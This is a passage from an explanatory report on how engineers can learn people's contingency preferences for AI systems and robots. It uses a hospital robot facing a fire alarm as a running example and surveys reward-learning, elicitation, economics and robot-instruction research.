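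In all these experiments, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the user, so the labels had none of the errors or hesitation a person's might have. The researchers wrote the navigation task's environment model by hand, and each question was about a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so it was easy to ask about the trap. For the digits, the reward model was trained on images of 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, but the model that generated the images had been trained on all ten digits. Neither test required the environment model to produce something new to it, as a hospital with no recorded alarms would.

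In both tasks, ReQueST lost its advantage when the test conditions matched the training conditions, doing about as well as the baselines or worse, since real trajectories are better training data for the conditions they come from. In the racing game, ReQueST kept its lead even though the starting conditions were the same in training and testing. This was mostly because the baselines seldom left the road and collected few examples of unsafe driving. Removing $J_-$ hurt ReQueST most in that game.

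### A test with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced the simulated users with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent had a first-person view of a 3D arena and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions to look at everything from many angles and stay away from the edge. The researchers trained an environment model on the 15,000 resulting recordings. Feedback took only another 10 hours. For each imaginary clip, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random movement. The search then chose 200 more with very high or very low predicted reward.

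Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's unsafe events in training were slips by contractors while they explored. But ReQueST's agent collected only two apples on average, while the conventional agent collected all three.

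The agent did much worse when contractors used simple labels (good, neutral and unsafe) instead of curves, barely managing to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had only those few examples of success to learn from. A hospital that showed its fire officer random imaginary deliveries would have the same problem, because few of them would include an alarm.

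Some of the contractors' recordings showed falls, and the environment model might have needed to learn from them. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every trajectory that contained an unsafe state. They retrained the environment model on the rest, generated new clips, collected new feedback and retrained the reward model. The resulting agent was about as safe as before.

This is encouraging, but it depends on having recordings of people close to the cliff edge, even if they never fall, because the contractors could mark those moments as bad. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe behaviour are almost the same. A fire alarm has no equivalent of standing near the edge, because it either sounds or it doesn't. No amount of feedback on quiet corridors would teach the reward model what an alarm means,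 so the engineers would need recordings of one, perhaps from a drill.

### When the imaginary run is wrong

In the 3D study, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had to guess at distances, and the researchers suspect that poor image quality caused most of the reward model's mistakes.

A clip can also look clear but show the wrong outcome. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A model that predicts both future images and a success score rated 80% of 484 failures in simulation as likely successes. With a physical robot arm, a model trained further on only successful demonstrations produced images closer to success than to failure for 90% of failing actions. A fire officer shown such a clip might therefore approve a manoeuvre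 that would leave the cart wedged in a doorway.

Further training on altered actions, with their real outcomes, reduced the two figures to between 30% and 43% in simulation and to 33% on the arm. In the main simulated test, it also raised the share of successful actions that the model wrongly rated as failures from 31% to 38%. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that a model adapted using only successful demonstrations still generated realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. But a model that can show failures may still not show them for the actions that would really fail, and an officer judging a particular manoeuvre needs it to do so.

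ReQueST is also slow. Each query requires a long search, and the person has to stay available while the program alternates between searching and retraining. Kazantzidis and colleagues instead let the user "play" inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, where they can deliberately drive badly without damaging anything. The program then samples pairs of clips from these sessions, and the user says which is better and whether safety was the reason.

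The reason a user gives for preferring a clip changes how strongly the answer counts. In one example of the weighting, an ordinary preference gives the reward model a target probability of 0.75, which it meets when the clips' total rewards differ by about 1.1. If the user prefers a clip because the other is unsafe, the target is 1, and training keeps pushing the totals apart. In experiments with real users and racing games, playing in the simulator took much less computing time than other ways of generating clips. Giving safety reasons could make the final agent safer, though it sometimes performed worse. The fire officer could use this method to drive a simulated robot into a lift during an alarm, if the simulator includes alarms.

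### Questions in words

Asking about a hypothetical situation in words doesn't require a simulator. A fire officer can understand the question "The alarm sounds while you are carrying blood and the theatre is 30 metres away. Do you carry on?" even if nobody has ever recorded such a run. A language model can write hundreds of questions like it.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 participants. In their method, GATE ("generative active task elicitation"), a language model generates questions for a person to answer, and another copy of the model predicts the person's decisions from the transcript. The questions took three forms: made-up edge cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open questions. The topics were which articles a person would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when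 it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

Participants either answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes or wrote a paragraph of instructions, and then judged a set of new cases. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the answers people chose. GPT-4 predicted those answers better from questioning than from written instructions in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 when the researchers also counted how quickly the information came in. Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions on all three topics, although the study was too small to establish that advantage for the moral topic. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

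For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with participants' own written instructions than with no information. The difference may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". In this report's terms, specification failed because the written rule did not match what the person wanted in a concrete case. The same could happen if a fire officer writes "always clear the corridor" without thinking about the blood.

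Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The model then predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 71% of the time when given the instructions and 74% when given the earlier choices, and two of those choices were enough to match the instructions.

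The average gap is less than half a choice in 13, but results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. Participants who had to pick one method for their own agent did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. The problem seems to be how participants wrote their instructions, since instructions that an AI wrote for them did about as well as the choices. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, whereas a hospital that used judgements about lunches to predict a decision about blood would be generalising between less similar cases.

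General questions do not fill that kind of gap. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked for personal stories and based its follow-up questions on the answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses from the transcripts. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person. Guessing the most common response scored 40.7%.

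To find out why, Su and colleagues had another AI model examine the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual response over the alternatives. Across 782 pairings of a person with a dilemma, only 9 transcripts contained an explicit statement about that kind of situation. People had described values and habits that were relevant to most of the dilemmas but didn't determine how they would respond.

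Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios structured like the decisions to be predicted, though they have not shown that these work. Their fixed follow-up questions, such as one about a forced compromise, did not improve the predictions. Still, the result suggests that an hour of talking with the fire officer about safety in general would help less than a few minutes on blood, lifts and blocked doors. But the officer might not stand by those answers in a real fire.

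### Which cases to ask about

A language model can produce far more cases than an officer has time to judge, so the engineers need a way to choose which ones to ask about. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) applies the idea behind $J_u$ to language. The model lists many possible readings of a task and picks a question whose answer will rule out as many of them as possible. If eight readings of "clear the corridor" are equally plausible and each answer eliminates half of those left, three questions are enough. The benefit depends on the list, because the model won't choose a question to test a reading it hasn't listed.

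A prompt in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) comes even closer to the trolley example. It gives a language model two versions of a policy and asks for three short, realistic scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. The paper uses this prompt to measure how ambiguous a policy is, but a hospital could use it to compare "clear the corridor" with "clear the corridor unless a patient is waiting for the delivery". The model should produce the scenario about the blood almost immediately.

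Other systems learn which questions to ask. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) trains on many earlier respondents' answers to find questions that predict the answers to others, so a survey of 5 questions might replace one of 1,000. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns which preferences tend to go together across people. It then asks up to a fixed number of questions, choosing those that should be most informative and updating its estimate after each answer. Both methods suit a shop or a tutoring service with thousands of past users better than a hospital with one fire officer.

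Training a model to ask better questions has had partial success. *ADAPT* (2025) tests whether an assistant can discover simulated users' hidden preferences while doing household-style tasks for them. The best question-asking model beat simpler approaches but did worse than a teacher that already knew the preferences, and it asked more questions than it needed. *TO-GATE* (2025) reports better questions and better final responses than earlier methods, but GPT-4 generated the conversations, so the result may not hold for real people.

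Getting varied examples is harder than getting many of them. In a user study for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants who used a language model to generate test examples complained that the examples in each batch were too similar. ReQueST's search for novel images had a similar problem. It kept producing the same few of the ten digits, although the images were far apart by its own measure. If an officer answers twenty versions of the question about blood, we still don't know how the officer would answer one about a spill or a power cut.

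One way to spread the questions out is to start from principles instead of earlier cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that people first choose the principles they want an AI to follow, and then decide sample cases that a program generates from those principles. If a case involves several principles, people who chose different ones would also decide it. If they all reach the same decision, the developer can use it without settling which principle matters more. In the hospital, the fire officer and the head surgeon might never agree on a general rule about alarms, but both might let a robot carrying blood finish its last 30 metres. Nobody has yet tested whether this method improves an AI's behaviour.

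## How well people's hypothetical answers match their later choices

Engineers who train a robot on a fire officer's answers to hypothetical questions assume that the officer would give the same answers next week and would want the same thing in a real emergency. Economists and psychologists have tested both assumptions on other people, using games, surveys and staged dilemmas.

### Choosing in advance and choosing on the spot

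In some two-player economics experiments, the second player responds after seeing the first player's move. This is the *direct-response method*. In the *strategy method*, the second player commits beforehand to a response for every move the first player could make, and the experimenters carry out the one for the move the first player actually makes.

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game that shows why economists like the strategy method, which asks players what they would do in situations they may never reach. The first player could choose a fixed payment for both players or let the second player decide. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player decide, so direct response would have given the researchers 5 decisions by second players, while the strategy method gave them 66. A hospital has the same reason to ask people what they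 would do during a fire alarm instead of waiting for one.

In the ultimatum game, a standard test, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Suppose the sum is 50 cents and offers go up in steps of 5 cents. Under the strategy method, the responder marks "accept" or "reject" beside each of the 11 possible offers. If she accepts only offers of 20 cents or more and the proposer then offers 15 cents, both players get nothing, and she can't reconsider. Under direct response, she sees the 15-cent offer before deciding. The standard view in game theory is that she should make the same decision either way.

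People's hypothetical answers don't always match their later choices. Brandts and Charness report an experiment by Oxoby and McLeish in which players split 10 units. Overall acceptance rates were similar, at 82% when responders decided in advance which offers they would accept (the strategy method) and 77% when they decided after receiving an offer (direct response). But when the offer was 2 units, 39% of responders accepted it in advance and nobody accepted it on the spot.

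### What 29 comparisons found

Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results, such as similar averages with a gap in one part of the game. In some of the 16, participants could revise their plans once they knew what had happened, but few did. In one, only 2 of 63 people changed a decision about insuring their winnings, though the rest may have just disliked changing their minds.

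The clearest gap was in punishment. In all five studies that allowed a comparison, people punished others more when responding in the moment (direct response) than when planning their responses in advance (the strategy method). In one study, a player could send a misleading message and then make a choice that hurt the other player. Victims punished this 56% of the time under direct response and 28% of the time under the strategy method. If the method made no difference, the chance that all five studies would find more punishment under direct response is 1 in 32. Whether a study involved emotion in general did not predict whether it found a gap.

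Brandts and Charness also looked at how many choices people had to make in advance. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons with at most two choices, even though one might expect two possibilities to be easier to imagine than twenty. Of the 16 comparisons with three or more choices, ten showed no difference and six had mixed results. Three of the four clear differences came from games that people played only once, which is weak evidence that experience reduces the difference.

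Most of these studies compared group averages, which can match even when individuals are inconsistent. In a market-entry game, for example, the two methods produced about the same number of entries, but individual players behaved differently. A hospital with one fire officer can't assume that such differences will cancel out.

*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a much larger experiment, which assigned over 8,000 online participants to one method or the other in two simple games. Planning in advance did not change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. It made them less likely to reject fair offers and to reward players who had failed to cooperate, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. Rejecting an unfair offer is a kind of punishment, so the lack of a difference in those rejections counts against the pattern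 in the five small studies. However, the games used neutral wording, and players may feel less anger at a low offer than at a lie.

### When a strict rule costs nothing to write

In *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, Chen and Schonger (2023) argue that the two methods are equivalent if one looks only at payments, but that people also care about other things. A person's plan for one offer can affect how much they value the outcome even when a different offer arrives.

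Suppose a responder gets satisfaction worth 6 cents from standing up to a stingy proposer. If she sees an offer of 10 cents, she accepts it, because 10 is more than 6. Now suppose she has to decide in advance and thinks that offer has a 5% chance. If committing to refuse it gives her the same satisfaction whatever the proposer does, then writing "reject" is worth 6 cents and has an expected cost of $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ cents. She therefore writes "reject", although she would accept the offer if she saw it.

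A fire officer could be in a similar position. On nearly every day of the year, the rule "every robot stops for every alarm" has no downside, and it looks responsible.

In Chen and Schonger's online experiment, responders accepted offers 20 percentage points less often under the strategy method. In a laboratory experiment with 418 people, the gap was 18 points after adjusting for the size of the offers. It was 27 points when the researchers renamed the proposer "dictator" and the respondent "subject", although the increase could be due to chance. These participants were harsher when they decided in advance, whereas those in the five punishment studies were more lenient. Engineers therefore can't correct for the gap by making every planned answer a little stricter or softer.

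People's answers can also depend on the form of the question. Brandts and Charness describe Blount and Bazerman's experiment with a $10 ultimatum game. Participants who named the smallest amount they would accept gave a median of $5.00, while those who considered specific offers would accept $2.50. Chen and Schonger made a similar comparison and found a gap of only about 4 percentage points in acceptance rates, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, an officer who states a general limit should check it against some individual cases.

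### The same question, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their details to make the pairs harder to recognise.

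The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. For three of the repeated pairs, nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, and participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial. In one, participants' choices split 53% to 47%. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for 5 years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had been waiting for 3 and had no elderly dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

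On the controversial pairs, participants gave their usual answer 86% to 88% of the time on average. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers at around 10% to 18%. Participants varied widely, and some split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

People do not seem to change their answers out of carelessness. They took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair above, versus 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They could go back and undo a choice, but did so less than 2% of the time. Answers changed most often when the rest of a person's choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied.

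This instability carries over to models trained on the answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80% of the time. For models of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule, they matched 89% of the time, so some of the mismatch comes from having only 60 answers per session, and the rest probably comes from inconsistency in people's answers.

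### Real mice and real shocks

A person can answer a hypothetical question consistently and still act differently when the situation is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* with a version of the trolley problem. Students entered a laboratory one at a time and saw a cage with five mice, a cage with one mouse, and an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know this in advance.

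Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% did nothing to save the five mice. Of the 83 others who only read a description, 34% said they would do nothing. All the students had also judged ten written trolley-type dilemmas. These judgements predicted the answers to the written mouse question but did not significantly predict what students did in the laboratory. They did predict how much doubt and discomfort the students felt there.

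In one of several replies, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) directly compared how well the written dilemmas predicted the two kinds of choice and found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept this but point out that the study was too small for that test, which they call "far from conclusive".

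Other replies questioned what the experiment could show. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, argue that such dilemmas are most useful for contrasting cases, such as diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it, and that researchers should not expect them to classify individuals. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, cite their earlier experiments with real consequences. In one, participants' choices affected donated meals for children. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people may treat a lost benefit differently from a painful shock.

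Later studies found that what people say they would do predicts what they do, but not strongly. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues had 794 participants decide whether two people or one would get a real, painful shock. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. When participants faced the choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Their first answer didn't cover what to do once someone had already suffered.

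In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 players had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen to minimise harm on those questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to do so with real money. Other earlier choices, such as actively causing needless harm, were weaker predictors. The stakes were small, but any link after that long is notable.

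Even a large gap would not prove the hypothetical answer wrong, because the engineers want to know what the robot should do, which may differ from what the officer would do under pressure. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment, *What we say and what we do* (2012), in which people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the pain were real. A hospital would presumably prefer its robots to follow what those people said rather than what they did. With the mice, by contrast, the students who faced the real cages were more willing to reduce the total harm.

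### What to ask once and what to ask again

The officer can probably settle the easy cases in one sitting. Hardly anyone would let a robot carrying lunch block an exit during a fire, and people's answers to questions like that barely change. The engineers can spend their time checking that the robot learns the rule.

The robot carrying blood is a closer call, so the engineers should ask about it on several days, with the details in a different order. If the officer gives their usual answer 86% of the time, engineers who ask only once have a 14% chance of recording the other one. Taking the majority of three answers cuts this to about 5%, and of five answers to about 2%, provided that the officer isn't just repeating a remembered answer. An officer who splits evenly has no usual answer, so the hospital has to decide, perhaps by bringing in the head surgeon, and write down the reason.

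Repeating the question won't help if the officer gives the same answer every time without grasping what the situation would be like. Officers are most likely to fail to grasp situations in which someone is suffering in front of them, they are angry, or the right choice depends on what has just happened. If a ward has already waited 20 minutes for a lift, a question about blocking that lift should mention the wait. A drill or a simulated run would show the officer more than a written question.

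When the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967, he included this kind of experience. His participants first played the game move by move, then wrote complete strategies and revised them as the experiment went on. Most later experiments dropped the first stage to save time. A hospital could include that stage by running a fire drill with the robots before the officer writes the plan, and another afterwards to see what the officer wants to change.

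## Telling compared with showing

A fire officer can tell a robot what to do in a fire, or demonstrate by driving the robot through a drill. The instruction "if the fire alarm sounds, clear the corridor" applies on any floor, at any hour and with any cargo, because it specifies only the condition and the action. A drill involves a particular corridor, time and cart, so the robot has to work out which of those details matter.

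### Teaching people by message and by example

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared telling with showing in a two-player online game. The learner collected objects on the screen, but only the teacher could see which earned a point and which lost one. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent the learner a message, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. At the end, learners said what each kind was worth.

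The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Intermediate rules combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. Among the 208 pairs who finished, messages worked better overall, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest.

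Learners who only watched also tended to settle on rules that were too simple. Someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles, for example, may conclude that all triangles are good. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but a hospital has reason to take it seriously. The rule "clear the corridor during an alarm unless you are carrying blood" depends on both the alarm and the cargo, and a robot that has seen only a few drills with lunch carts could easily settle on "always clear the corridor".

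A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why messages work. The researchers hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some of the teachers. These teachers could see only where the good and bad objects were. Those who taught by message had to point out particular objects ("top left the top 2 are negative"), and their learners did much worse. Hiding the features made little difference to demonstrations. Three quarters of the demonstrations were the highest-scoring play available, which a teacher can produce without knowing what the good objects have in common.

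People who taught the intermediate rules by demonstration found the game easy, even though their learners found it hard. A robot operator could likewise finish 500 good runs believing they had made everything clear.

An earlier game by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, measured the cost of perceiving different things. Here objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, and the learners' average final scores were:

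| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't help. But when the teacher could see it, messages conveyed finer distinctions. Only learners who got these messages gave the right weight to a combination such as "pink circle", while learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to favour circles of any colour.

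A robot and a fire officer do not perceive the same things. If the officer writes "keep clear of the exits", the robot may detect doors but be unable to tell which are exits. The officer can instead steer the robot clear of the exits without naming them, but then the robot has to work out what those doors have in common.

### The missing "else"

Software that turns recordings of a person's actions into programs has had this problem for over forty years. Halbert's *SmallStar* describes a system from the early 1980s that recorded office tasks. Suppose a folder contains A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, and the user deletes the first and the third. The user may have meant to delete every file ending in ".BAS", every file beginning with "A", or only files that do both. Halbert chose not to have the software guess. SmallStar recorded a fixed sequence of steps, and users who wanted an "if" added it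 afterwards by editing the recording.

No inference method could have let SmallStar work out the "if" from a single recording. When someone orders an iced coffee on a hot day, the recording shows the order, but not that the heat was the reason or what the person would have ordered in the cold. *ValiAssist* (2026) addresses the same gap in a tool that learns from instructors' corrections to feedback on students' programs. A correction shows what to change but not when to make the same change again, so the instructor has to inspect where the inferred rule would apply.

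People also leave gaps when they give instructions in words. Radensky, Li and Myers (2018), in *How End Users Express Conditionals in Programming by Demonstration for Mobile Apps*, asked 39 participants to explain to a phone assistant how a task should change with circumstances. Of these, 56% gave at least one answer with no "else", although every example they had seen included one. Some of these gaps are harmless. Someone who wants an Uber if the nearest public transport is more than half a mile away presumably wants public transport otherwise. But an instruction to play upbeat music until 8pm leaves unclear what to play afterwards.

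*Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) describes PUMICE, a phone assistant that asks the user for what an instruction leaves out. Given "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino," PUMICE first asks how to tell whether it's hot. The user answers that the temperature must be above 85 degrees Fahrenheit and shows where to find it in a weather app. PUMICE then asks how to order the drink, and the user demonstrates in the Starbucks app. Finally it asks, "What should I do if it's not hot?" The user can reply "Order a cup of Hot Latte" without another demonstration, because PUMICE has already learned to order anything on the menu.

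After a tutorial, all ten participants in a laboratory study got PUMICE to perform four tasks correctly, each taking 19 to 25 minutes in total. The researchers had no comparable system to test it against. Separately, when people described conditions from memory, 33% used vague terms such as "daytime", but only 9% did so when they could see a screenshot with the relevant information. A fire officer writing a contingency plan should perhaps do so while looking at what the robot's sensors report.

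PUMICE asks only what to do when a condition the user has already mentioned doesn't hold, so it will never ask about a fire alarm if the user hasn't mentioned one. Some later systems therefore let people add to a program while it runs. *DiLogics* (2023) does this for tasks on websites. In *See and Switch* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm checks its camera at each point where the task can branch. If a door that was open in the first demonstration is now closed, the arm can stop and ask for a new demonstration, which becomes another branch.

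In tests with eight novice users, the robot arm's software chose the right branch up to 90.6% of the time. It detected unfamiliar situations with over 90% accuracy at 47 of 79 branching points. This approach suits a closed door much better than a fire, because nobody has time to teach the robot during a fire.

### Robots that learn from both

In *Teaching Robots with Show and Tell*, Murray, Gupta and Cakmak (2024) had people narrate a task while demonstrating it once. The language model GPT-4 then wrote a program for the robot from the narration and the video. One person opened a drawer and said, "Open the drawer like this, but only if the drawer is not already open". The resulting program used an image model to check whether the drawer was open, and copied the person's movement only if it was closed.

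On tasks with a condition like this, the robot succeeded 39% of the time with the demonstration alone, 64% with the words alone and 93% with both. On simple tasks, the rates were 85%, 81% and 94%. Adding words to the demonstration helped far more on tasks with a condition than on simple ones. It helped even more when the robot had to repeat an action for every object of a certain kind (from 12% to 85%), or when the person made a mistake while demonstrating and then corrected it (from 6% to 91%).

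Describing a task in words can also greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. DeL-TaCo, which trains a robot on a demonstration and a sentence for each task, outperformed versions that used only one of the two by 5% to 11% on objects of unfamiliar colours and shapes. DeL-TaCo had not trained on any demonstrations of the new tasks, and the version without sentences needed about 50 more demonstrations per task to match it.

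Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to tell a robot which details to ignore. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

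$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\left|r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\right|$$

Here $r(s \mid \ell)$ is the learned reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state after a random change to its $j$-th number. The mark $m_j$ is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 otherwise. The instruction concerns only the laptop, so if shifting the person's position changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty grows by 0.3, while shifting the laptop adds nothing to the penalty.

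An earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. That method also received the instructions, so the figure measures the benefit of using language in this way, not the benefit of language over demonstrations alone.

Demonstrations can also clarify the words. If someone says only "stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time.

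This method could stop the hospital's robot from treating bright corridors as a cue for lunch. It would help less with the alarm, because marking the alarm as relevant only removes the penalty for reacting to it. If the alarm is silent in every recording, the robot still has no example of how to react.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

A robot that has practised one task in a scene may keep doing that task when asked for another. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 new tasks in scenes based on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark described earlier. For example, the robot might see a familiar table but be told to pick up an object that had only been part of the background.

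π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, managed 0.4% and 78.6%. Some failures on the new tasks might just mean that the robot lacked the skill to finish them, so the researchers also recorded which objects it touched. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 31% of trials, and the one from the old task in 66%.

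The cause seems to be the training data. On LIBERO's original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69% of the time without any instruction, and π0.5 succeeded 52% of the time, because the scene was usually enough to identify the task. When the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

The same thing happened with a real robot arm. The researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. It touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one.

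Fang and colleagues propose a partial remedy that exaggerates the effect of the instruction. The robot computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another from the camera image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and then carries out

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega$ set to 1.5, as it was for π0.5, a gripper that would move 10 cm to the right without the instruction and 4 cm with it moves $10 + 1.5 \times (4 - 10) = 1$ cm. The best version of this method raised π0.5's success on the new simulated tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. On four tasks with the real arm, a few demonstrations helped more than the method did. Without the method, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. Adding the method to two demonstrations of each raised this to 30.

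*CAST* (2025) found a similar fault in navigation robots. A model with ordinary training moved around well but largely ignored instructions. Adding labels for other actions the robot could have taken in the same scenes made it follow instructions better. In object-handling tasks where several actions were plausible, these labels doubled the success rate.

Instructions do affect what these robots do, but sometimes by setting off a familiar task instead of the one requested. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed the scene or the instruction in 381 trials with π0.5, and it fell back on a familiar behaviour in 69% of them. Sometimes it repeated the original task, and sometimes a new instruction set off a different task from its training. A newer model, GR00T-N1.7, fell back on familiar behaviour in 73% of the trials. The robots could also adjust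 their aim while doing the wrong thing. When the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them, π0.5 followed the shift but reached for whichever object was now in the usual place.

In most of the training data, the instruction alone identified a narrow set of movements. A model can therefore fit the demonstrations equally well by understanding the request or by looking up the nearest familiar instruction and replaying the movements that went with it.

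To separate the two, Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of demonstrations that shared an instruction but showed different scenes, each requiring a different movement. A real robot arm trained on 400 demonstrations paired this way succeeded with objects in new positions in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 3 of 40 after training on 400 demonstrations without the pairing. The hospital could do the same by recording the same delivery with the alarm silent and with it sounding.

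The robot has to tell the two cases apart. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the movement required but left the main landmarks in roughly the same parts of the camera image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Fire drills could confuse the hospital's robot in the same way if its microphone were too weak to pick up the alarm, because it would see the operator abandon some deliveries for no apparent reason.

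## Instructions that apply only when a condition arises

If the hospital's robot runs on a language model, the fire officer can write the contingency plan into its *prompt*, the text the model reads before it acts. Nobody has to retrain the model, and the officer can state the rule in their own words.

The robot still has to remember the instruction, notice the alarm, act then and not before, and drop the plan if the officer cancels it. Psychologists call this ability *prospective memory*. It fails when a person who knows they have a letter to post walks past the postbox without posting it.

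### A simulated week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) adapts a board game that psychologists developed to study prospective memory in older people. An AI agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday actions to advance the day. It also sees a menu of errands and can do any of them, or none.

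The week contains 81 scored errands. Some depend on an event, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast, and others on the time, such as emailing the library at 11:50. Over the week, the menus include 74 decoys, along with real errands that are not due yet. The agent hears about seven errands at least a day before they are due. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or change earlier instructions.

Some triggers never appear in the scene. The agent has to find them by querying one of 11 hidden channels, which include a clock, an email inbox and an appointment portal. The researchers checked that an agent that always looked in the right places could do every errand on time.

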